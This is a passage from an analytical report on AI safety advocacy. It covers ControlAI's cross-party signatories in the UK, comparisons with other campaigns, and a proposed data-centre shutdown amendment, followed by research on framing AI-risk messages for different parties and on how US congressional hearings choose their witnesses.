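| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 1% | 4 | 9% | 100% |
| SDLP and Alliance | 3 | Under 1% | 2 | 5% | 67% |
| Others and independents | 21 | 3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The campaign was cross-party, but its signatories in the Commons were not in proportion to each party's seats. The SNP, the Greens, Plaid Cymru and two Northern Irish parties, the SDLP and Alliance, won 3% of the seats and supplied 34% of the signatories. Three Conservatives and one Liberal Democrat signed, compared with about eight and five if signatures had been proportional to seats. The gap between Labour and the Conservatives is less certain. If the 28 signatories from those two parties had been drawn at random from their MPs, three or fewer would be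 Conservatives nearly one time in ten.

Labour's figure may also understate interest among its backbenchers, because ministers cannot easily sign a statement that presses their own government to act. Several of the MPs who did sign had little to lose by annoying the leadership. Since the 2024 election, Labour had temporarily suspended at least four of the 25 who signed (John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman) from the parliamentary party after they voted against the government.

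Conservatives are much better represented among the peers on the list. They account for 17 of the 44, or 39%, while about a third of the House of Lords is Conservative. One of them, Viscount Camrose, was minister for AI in the last Conservative government. About nine of the peers are Labour, three are Liberal Democrats and one belongs to Plaid Cymru. The other 14, including two bishops, sit without a party.

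Of the 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures, nine belong to the SNP, six to Labour and two to the Conservatives. None of the seven from Northern Ireland belongs to Sinn Féin or the Democratic Unionist Party, the two largest parties in the Assembly. The other 25 sat in the Scottish Parliament or the Senedd. Both held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count, so some of the 125 signatories left office soon after the total appeared.

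### Whether background mattered more than party

García Martínez found that meetings with different parties mostly felt alike, though she had expected them to differ. She thought party mattered less than other factors, such as whether a lawmaker had studied computer science, worked on related legislation, taken an interest in environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. Even seniority sometimes made more difference than party.

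The list of signatories cannot confirm or refute García Martínez's account, because she was describing how meetings felt, not who signed afterwards. She also has not published the number of meetings with each party.

Party helps predict which MPs signed. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 is on the list, which would be very unlikely if only personal background mattered. An interest in environmental problems could explain why the Greens signed, but that interest is hard to separate from their party. Personal contact could also explain the pattern, since one supporter in a party with four MPs can easily introduce the other three to the campaign.

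García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to say that a briefing wasted their time, so advocates should look for actions such as a signature or an introduction. By that standard, the parties in the Commons did differ.

The best evidence for her view comes from the Conservatives. About 6% of Conservative peers signed, compared with 2% of Conservative MPs. Peers never face voters and have less to fear from party managers, so taking an unusual public position is less risky for them. This suggests that a politician's job can matter as much as their party.

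### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They declared a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft, and the article recommends giving it more money.

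The table gives their figures. "Staff" means their estimate of the number of full-time employees who worked on Parliament or an equivalent target.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time taken | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 legislators | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
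| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a Commons motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of Conservative MPs | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
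| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed a pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown |

ControlAI recruited about 94 legislators a year, or 31 for each of its three advisers. Only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask recruited at a similar rate. Most of the other campaigns asked for a smaller commitment or had an advantage ControlAI lacked, such as founders with contacts in Parliament or celebrity supporters. Boris Johnson, for example, signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch.

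The result depends heavily on which signatories are counted. The People's Pledge recruited only MPs, whereas about 46 of ControlAI's 125 signatories were MPs. ControlAI therefore recruited roughly 35 MPs a year, well below the People's Pledge's 87 and about the same as Zero Hour, which recruited 192 in five and a half years. Zero Hour also had fewer staff working on Parliament. Its rate for MPs and peers together was between 22 and 45 per employee, so ControlAI's 31 is not clearly better.

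The rate also depends on the start date. lgonza dates the campaign from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that she began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures that September. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 legislators a year to about 75, which is still fast for a group of this size.

lgonza argues that ControlAI had an unusually hard subject, because almost no legislator anywhere had publicly acknowledged extinction risk before it started. But the government had already promised to regulate powerful AI, and the experts' warning about extinction had been public since 2023. ControlAI also had a favourable YouGov poll, which it had helped to run, in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The idea was new to most parliamentarians, but it was easier to defend than the comparison suggests.

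Speed of recruitment is also a poor indicator of results. The Big Ask helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum. The paper acknowledges that ControlAI had achieved nothing comparable.

### Industry's access to ministers

ControlAI mostly met backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies met the ministers who decide government policy. In the government's published records for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI.

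The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of the industry's meetings, or about five a week. (A caption in the same article gives the figure as 350 without explaining the difference.) Industry voices outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

The contrast is real but hard to measure. lgonza's count covers only ministers' meetings. It leaves out almost all of ControlAI's work, as well as companies' meetings with MPs and ministers' political advisers. Companies discuss investment and public contracts as well as safety rules, so the 530 meetings were not all attempts to prevent regulation.

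When ControlAI's campaign passed 100 signatories in December 2025, the department did not change its position. A spokesperson replied that AI "is already regulated in the UK", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. The politics had shifted somewhat by the following summer, when a new prime minister appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet.

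The Labour peer Luciana Berger, one of the campaign's leading supporters, welcomed that appointment. She said that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and heavy investment in British AI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*). The investment goal, which the industry shares, shows how a supporter can bring her own aims to a campaign.

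### From signatures to debates and amendments

In January 2026 peers discussed superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them on an international moratorium. According to García Martínez, peers repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans and whether it would consider a prohibition. lgonza says ControlAI "spearheaded" both debates. A debate makes a minister answer in public but does not change the law. By May the Commons committee that allocates time to backbenchers had also approved a debate on the risks of advanced AI.

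The campaign first led to a proposed amendment to a bill on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help. It would have given the government "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency.

The government could have used these powers only if it reasonably believed that AI had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. It would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would have had to report to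 Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent. Eight of them are on ControlAI's public list of supporters. The three who are not are the Conservative George Freeman, Labour's Samantha Niblett and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

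The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the debate, in which MPs considered NC12 together with many other amendments. The opening speeches covered other subjects, including attacks on retailers, dependence on American cloud companies and Chinese-made components.

MPs then voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. They did not vote on NC12, and a backbench amendment that never reaches a vote normally lapses. The bill passed its final Commons stage the same day. By early September it was in the Lords, where any peer could propose a similar clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed ControlAI's statement, was already tabling amendments on other parts of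 the bill.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would go much further than NC12 by making it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK, with large fines or prison as possible penalties. It would also restrict work that could lead to superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti described the bill as the first of its kind in the world and said it had cross-party support. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers it alongside an American bill with the same aim.

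Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely pass without government support. ControlAI would therefore need to win over ministers, the group it had met least.

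## Message and messenger when speaking to different parties

The best experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI did not mention catastrophic risk, and the main tests of messages about catastrophic risk surveyed the public instead of legislators. Without that evidence, advocates disagree about whether to use the same message with every party. ControlAI presents the risk of extinction to all of them, while other groups recommend starting with jobs, children or weapons. In 2026, conservative activists also began asking for strict AI rules, which gave Republicans messengers from their own side. But critics continued to question who funds AI safety groups.

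### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

In late 2021 two political scientists, working with an AI think tank, emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each email gave information about AI and invited the legislator to a webinar. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the experiment, in which the researchers randomly chose which of six versions of the email each office received.

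Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, the email stressed either economic and technological competition or the social and ethical effects of AI. One story covered the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another told how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error.

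The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the share to 13.4%. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, but not better.

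*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competition, regardless of party. So advocates have little reason to assume that Republican offices want to hear only about China. Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws.

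The experiment can't show how legislators respond to catastrophic risk. Both stories concerned things that had already happened or were under way, whereas an advocate who warns of extinction describes something unprecedented. The emails also came from a non-partisan think tank, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Clicking a link is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to a meeting, and members of Congress have more staff and receive far more requests than most state legislators.

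### The case for one message

García Martínez of ControlAI thinks advocates should make the same argument to every party. She argues that a lawmaker who agrees only after hearing an altered version has not been persuaded of the actual problem, and that the inconsistency will become obvious. She advises advocates never to make an argument that others can't repeat. This matters for her campaign because it depends on supporters describing the risk to their colleagues, often in other parties.

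She also distrusts early advice to soften a message. When a few early readers of ControlAI's statement warned her against the word "extinction", she would have changed a minor detail on the advice of so few people, but not a core claim that mattered to her.

Parliamentarians signed a statement containing the word, but it is unclear whether the word helped, because ControlAI never offered a similar group a statement without it. Most of the signatories also signed after a long briefing or an introduction from a colleague, so their signatures are weak evidence about what to put in the first line of an email.

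García Martínez adapts her briefings to the listener. She chooses explanations and examples that she thinks will interest them, and she tries to mention early what they could do about the problem. She rules out changing the claim itself to suit a party.

### The case for starting elsewhere

Other advocates think extinction is a poor place to start. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The paper recommends talking about harms people already worry about, which would create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

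To test this, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

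Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, later ran a larger trial. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group had planned to compare how different AI harms affected people's intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. The trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. The table compares the two studies.

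| Subject | United States, October 2025 | Britain, March 2026 (index score) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Strongest theme on average | 58 |
| Children | Also strong, with the least variation between messages | Not reported separately |
| Relationships | Not a separate theme | 38 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest overall, but stronger among Trump voters and the oldest people | Not reported |
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
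| Human extinction | Weakest theme | 14 |

Extinction came last in both the United States and Britain, which is the best evidence for starting with another subject. The findings are less consistent on what that subject should be. Jobs came first in the American survey but scored only 58 in Britain, where the strongest subject was not included in the American survey. In the American researchers' focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

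The American survey also measured which messages people preferred, not what effect the messages had. When people have to choose, some message must come last, even if most of them find it persuasive. The survey tested only three messages per theme, so one weak message could noticeably lower a theme's score. A single line about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged about zero. A better-written set of extinction messages might therefore have scored higher.

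The researchers' employers have an interest in the survey's results. They work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign or advise on AI, and for Blue State, a communications agency whose founders came from Democratic presidential campaigning. A Republican staffer who received the survey as proof of what conservatives want might notice Blue State's Democratic origins.

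Above all, both studies surveyed ordinary people about what would move them to act. A voter reads only one sentence, but a legislator in a briefing can ask questions for half an hour. Extinction might therefore be a weak subject for a mass petition and still work well in a private meeting. The survey results don't contradict ControlAI's signatures, because the two involve different audiences and tasks.

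### What tailoring can cost

Another objection to the extinction message is that it distracts people from the harm AI already causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on both sides. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with about 10,800 participants in the US and UK, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about current harms. According to the review, governments and funders could still neglect present problems even if individuals don't. But an advocate who raises both subjects with a legislator is unlikely to weaken the case for either.

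Starting with a popular subject has risks. An office that agrees to a meeting on children and chatbots may feel misled if the advocate then asks for a ban on superintelligence. It may also act only on the subject it agreed to discuss. Age checks for chatbots, for example, could protect children but would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control over a frontier model.

Tailoring messages to each party could also help to divide the parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study by Daniel Schiff and colleagues, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and four case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It identifies four factors that can make a new issue partisan, including competing definitions of the problem and the involvement of particular interest groups. Early AI bills attracted both parties partly because nobody was sure which party the subject was associated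 with. Cooperation became harder as AI became part of subjects already associated with one party.

An advocacy group that talked only about lost jobs to Democrats and only about China to Republicans would give the parties competing definitions of the problem. Each office might be friendlier as a result, but the two parties would want different laws. Environmental harm is the clearest example, since it scored highest in the British trial but has been associated with Democrats in the United States for decades.

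Weapons carry less of this risk, because they are part of the catastrophic risk that advocates already want to discuss. The American survey suggests that Republican voters are more open to this subject than to most others. An example can also make the subject less abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes research in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports, so advocates can be specific about a danger that hasn't happened yet.

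An advocate could begin by discussing such a weapon in every office and then explain loss of control, without changing the claim or the request. But some offices may address only weapons, as the four senators' 2024 framework did.

Advice on framing can also sound partisan. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm, which fits what García Martínez says about giving lawmakers something to do. But it also suggests explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and empower marginalised communities. Many Democratic offices would welcome that language, but many Republican offices would take it as a sign that the visitor was on the other side.

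### Why the messenger matters

Busy staffers can't check most technical claims about AI, so they look at who is making the claims to gauge whether a proposal will embarrass the member and who will defend the member if it does. A Republican who supports an AI rule can more easily deny that it is a Democratic idea if well-known conservatives have asked for it.

Research on climate change supports the idea that the messenger affects how people react to a message. Lybecker, McBeth and Sargent (2022), in *Agreement and Trust*, gave people the same stories from two fictional narrators, Organic Farmer Chris and Mechanic Pat. One group of participants, whom the researchers call "devotees", supported a story in favour of action on climate change more when Chris told it. They also supported an opposing story more when Chris told it, even though it went against their usual side. The study did not involve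 legislators, and the narrators differed in occupation rather than party.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, shows how this could work with AI. In 2026 the Trump administration was arguing that a confusing patchwork of state AI laws, some of them ideological, was holding companies back. The institute replied in *Patchwork or Consensus* that states had passed only 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, and that just 26 of the new laws regulated AI companies directly. Republican offices would have found the same numbers easier to ignore if a progressive group had published them.

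Using different messengers for different parties avoids the honesty problem that García Martínez raises, provided they all make the same claim and the same request. It can still backfire if a messenger brings along other causes.

### The conservative letter of May 2026

In a May 2026 letter, more than 60 conservatives asked President Trump to require government approval of the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised the letter. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, was the best-known signatory. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public, and its comparison of powerful AI with nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls.

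The signatories described the risk in terms of security and accountability. They warned that AI could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump* also quotes a warning that companies might use dangerous systems internally without releasing them. AI safety researchers share this concern.

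The letter used conservative language, but its request was among the strictest any group had made short of a ban. It resembled what the Center for AI Policy had sought from Congress. This suggests that advocates can change their vocabulary for a Republican audience without asking for less.

People who already worked in AI safety also signed the letter. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signatories, alongside Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and dozens of pastors and regional activists. A sceptical staffer could say that existing safety groups had found new allies to repeat their case, although Bannon had long warned about AI and already distrusted large technology companies.

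It is hard to tell whether the letter changed anything. Trump's early June order on sharing new models with the government was voluntary, and several large companies had agreed to early government access before the letter appeared. The Daily Beast reported that the administration was already considering an order of its own. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* adds, citing Axios, that officials who supported testing had not supported government approval, the letter's main demand. The letter was also addressed to the president, so it is only indirect evidence of what would persuade a Republican in Congress.

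Humans First later showed how a messenger's other aims can complicate an alliance. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Some safety groups support limits on exporting advanced chips, but visa restrictions would repel many Democrats and could affect the foreign researchers on whom AI safety work depends. If a group brings Humans First to a Republican meeting, Democratic offices will probably ask whether the group supports the whole platform.

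### Labour, faith and progressive groups

Unions have usually treated AI as a labor issue. In October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, announced a "workers first" AI agenda focused on jobs, surveillance and workers' rights. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went further in 2024, urging California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill he vetoed that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Unions can give a safety group credibility with Democrats and with populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley, but a union that joins to protect jobs may trade away the safety provisions first.

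Religious leaders have more standing with conservatives. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him supporting AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposing the building of autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. Their position was close to the Future of Life Institute's, but they presented it as a matter of faith. The pastors who signed the Humans First letter a year later did something similar. The American message survey did not include a religious theme, so advocates who use one are relying on judgement.

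On the left, Bernie Sanders has joined Bannon in calling for more oversight of AI, according to *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, September 2026). Each gives the other some protection against the charge of partisanship, though moderates in either party may not want to be seen with either man.

Broader coalitions have tended to form around smaller requests. That same month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They could make this request without agreeing on what the framework should contain.

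The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is an exception. It calls for the institute's conditional ban on superintelligence, and both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed it. The dangers it lists run from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to national security risks and, last, extinction. Signatories therefore endorsed the same words but could each point to a different reason. Of all these efforts, the statement comes closest to satisfying both sides of the dispute over tailoring.

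### Donors and political ties

In Republican offices, the most damaging criticism of AI safety groups concerns their funding. Critics connect the groups to wealthy donors who support Democrats and to effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good. Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department in November 2024 to examine whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would benefit it. Cruz raised the subject again in September 2026 with the posts he shared about Jacob Coxon.

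Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Federal campaign records show that Moskovitz gave tens of millions of dollars to help Democrats in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive and prominent effective altruist, gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats. His colleague Ryan Salame gave more than $20 million to Republicans. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, which made any link to him a liability in both parties.

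These records cover what the donors did with their own money and don't show that the groups used grants to help Democrats. Not all the donors fit the description, either. Jaan Tallinn, who gave money to the Center for AI Policy, is Estonian, and American law bars most foreign citizens from contributing to candidates. Because many donors' names are unpublished, neither the critics nor the groups can settle the question from public records alone.

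The Horizon Institute has responded by pointing to its independence from its funders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks's criticism by listing the ways his company had worked with the Trump administration. Other organisations have responded by hiring Republicans. Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, ran Republican campaigns in Texas, and Van Beek worked for John Thune before joining the Future of Life Institute.

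Public First Action, led by former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, chose to spend more on conservatives. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But Anthropic had given the group $20 million, so a Republican who shares Sacks's suspicion could extend it to this project.

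A conservative employee can get a hearing in a Republican office that a liberal one would not, but the employee's politics don't settle questions about who funds the group. An advocate visiting such an office therefore does better to name the group's main funders before the staffer looks them up, and to explain what those funders may and may not decide. A group that can't disclose its funders will find this harder with either party.

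## Getting invited to testify or to brief legislators

Congressional committees rarely take applications from people who want to testify. Their staff invite witnesses, usually people they already know or who were recommended by someone they trust, and the majority's staff fill most of the seats. A safety group with contacts in only one party can therefore lose most of its chances to testify if that party loses its majority in an election. At five prominent AI hearings between 2023 and 2025, most witnesses came from companies and only one from an advocacy group. Safety advocates had more success at informal and closed events, but those events left little record of which party's members attended.

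### How staff put a panel together

The committee's chair picks the hearing's subject and date. House and Senate rules generally require a week's public notice, but staff start looking for witnesses well before that, so an advocate who first calls after the notice appears has usually missed the chance. In the House, the majority commonly invites three witnesses and the minority invites one. House rules let the minority demand at least one day with its own witnesses, but the two sides usually agree on a joint panel beforehand. In the Senate, the chair and the ranking member sometimes agree on the whole witness list.

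Before inviting anyone, staff check what the person has written and said, and usually talk to them by phone. They want to know whether the witness will support the point their member hopes to make and can handle hostile questions. They are unlikely to invite someone whose old posts could embarrass the chair.

House rules require invited witnesses to submit a written statement. Witnesses from outside government must also provide a CV and disclose any related federal grants or contracts, and any related payments from foreign governments, from the previous three years. They must say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. Witnesses do not have to list private donors on the form, but any member can ask about them on camera.

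If a group knows only the majority's staff on a House committee and that party loses the chamber, the group goes from competing for three witness seats out of four to competing for one. Its contacts may also lose their jobs. The House minority typically gets about a third of a committee's staff budget, so a party that loses its majority has to cut roughly half its committee staff. Groups that know only Republican staff will face this in January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees in both chambers.

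An advocacy group that has relationships with both parties loses much less access when control of the Senate changes. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led a Senate subcommittee together in 2023. After Republicans won the Senate in 2024, Blumenthal lost his chair and Hawley became chair of another subcommittee, but they kept working together and later sponsored a bill on AI testing. An advocate who had briefed both offices still had a sponsor in the majority party.

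Advocates can contribute to a hearing without testifying. A friendly member may put a group's letter in the hearing record, and staff who write a legislator's questions often welcome suggestions. Members can also send witnesses written questions afterwards.

### Who testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023), the largest study of congressional witnesses, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018. It compares the mix of witnesses across committees and decades, and finds that partisan considerations affected how much committees relied on outsiders and which outsiders they asked. *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, Mclaren's summary of the study for the American Political Science Association, ranks partisan incentives first among the influences the study identified.

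The book *Hearings on the Hill* argues that members of Congress need other people's expertise, and that close competition for control of government affects what information they collect. This gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what legislators hear.

The book opens with a Senate hearing on the coronavirus in early 2020. The committee's chair, Lamar Alexander, called four witnesses to explain the danger, although he said he believed most people in the United States were at low risk. A committee may therefore invite experts on a danger its chair doubts, which is encouraging for AI safety advocates.

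Some committees call far more witnesses than others. According to *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*, the House committees that have historically called the most are Appropriations, Ways and Means, and Commerce (now Energy and Commerce).

This research has two main limits as a guide for advocates. Witness lists don't show who asked to testify and was ignored, and the data end in 2018, before Congress held most of its hearings on advanced AI.

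The table below counts witnesses at five later hearings by the job each person appeared under. The hearings are the three that Blumenthal and Hawley held on AI oversight in 2023, a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that Ted Cruz chaired in May 2025, and a June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on competition with China.

| Hearing | Companies | Universities | Think tanks | Advocacy groups |
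|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus | None | None |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | None | None |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, September 2023 | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia) | Woodrow Hartzog | None | None |
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | Altman, Smith, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave) | None | None | None |
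| House China committee, June 2025 | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | None | Thomas Mahnken | Mark Beall (AI Policy Network) |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Companies supplied ten of the sixteen witnesses, with Altman and Smith each appearing twice. These five hearings are well known and not a random sample. Counting hearings on chatbots and children, for example, would probably add more campaigners and parents.

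Two of the four academics, Bengio and Russell, are among the best-known scientists who warn about losing control of AI. A safety group that can't get its own director invited may do better to recommend a professor, whom legislative staff can present as independent.

Beall, a former Pentagon official and the only advocate in the table, testified at a hearing about why the United States must lead in AI. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the discussion was rhetoric about beating authoritarian governments, but that some members asked excellent questions. Ten months later, Beall spoke at another Republican-led event, where he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored key national security concerns. His experience suggests that Republican chairs are more willing to invite an advocate who can also talk about competition, though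 he is only one person.

### What the formats have in common and how they differ

A legislator who wants to hear about catastrophic risk can hold a formal hearing, a roundtable or a closed briefing. The organizer chooses the speakers in each case, but only a formal hearing gives the other party the right to call its own witnesses.

| Event | Convener | Format | Attendance by party |
|---|---|---|---|
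| Three Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings, May to September 2023 | Blumenthal (Democrat), with Hawley (Republican) | Public | Both parties asked questions |
| First AI Insight Forum, 13 September 2023 | Chuck Schumer (Democrat), with one other Democrat and two Republicans | Closed | More than 60 senators, party split not reported |
| Forum on doomsday scenarios, 6 December 2023 | The same four senators | Closed | Not reported |
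| House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, 16 April 2026 | Eric Burlison (Republican) | Informal, with press coverage | At least four Democrats and four Republicans |
| Senate briefing, 16 September 2026 | Bernie Sanders (independent) | Closed | Not reported |
| Canadian hearings, by early 2026 | Canadian Parliament | Parliamentary testimony | Not reported |

### The hearings of 2023

Altman told the first Judiciary subcommittee hearing that the government should license the most capable AI models. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. According to a podcast transcript from Longview Investigations, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. A witness who makes a good impression can thus influence whom legislators consult next.

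The second hearing dealt most directly with catastrophic risk. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, while Bengio and Russell discussed losing control of advanced systems. At the third, Dally of Nvidia countered that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction. Both hearings were public, and the testimony is still available.

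Four days before the third hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. It would have required companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body for the most sophisticated general-purpose models, but Congress did not pass it. The licence requirement resembled Altman's proposal, but both senators already wanted to regulate technology companies and might have suggested something similar without the hearings.

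### Schumer's closed forums

Schumer, then Senate majority leader, preferred closed meetings. Between September and December 2023 he held nine AI Insight Forums, organised with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023), published the day before the first forum, criticised the government for limiting who was in the conversation.

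Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that several of the industry's most famous leaders spoke that day. According to Raw Story's *Who runs Washington?*, upwards of 60 senators listened to about 20 executives, consumer advocates and ethicists but were not allowed to ask them questions. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats at the time, so at least nine of the senators must have been Republicans.

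The closed format annoyed members of both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that Massachusetts had not sent her to Washington "not to ask questions." Hawley boycotted the forum and said the companies were really discussing how senators could help them make money. But Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, found the meeting surprisingly informative and mentioned Musk's warning that AI posed a "civilization risk."

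Safety groups had a better opportunity at the December forum, "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell took part again, along with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

Sceptics also contributed. In its written *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to claims that AI developers were "playing God". It pointed out that critics had used the same phrase against genetic engineering and artificial insemination, and it considered such language deliberately polarising.

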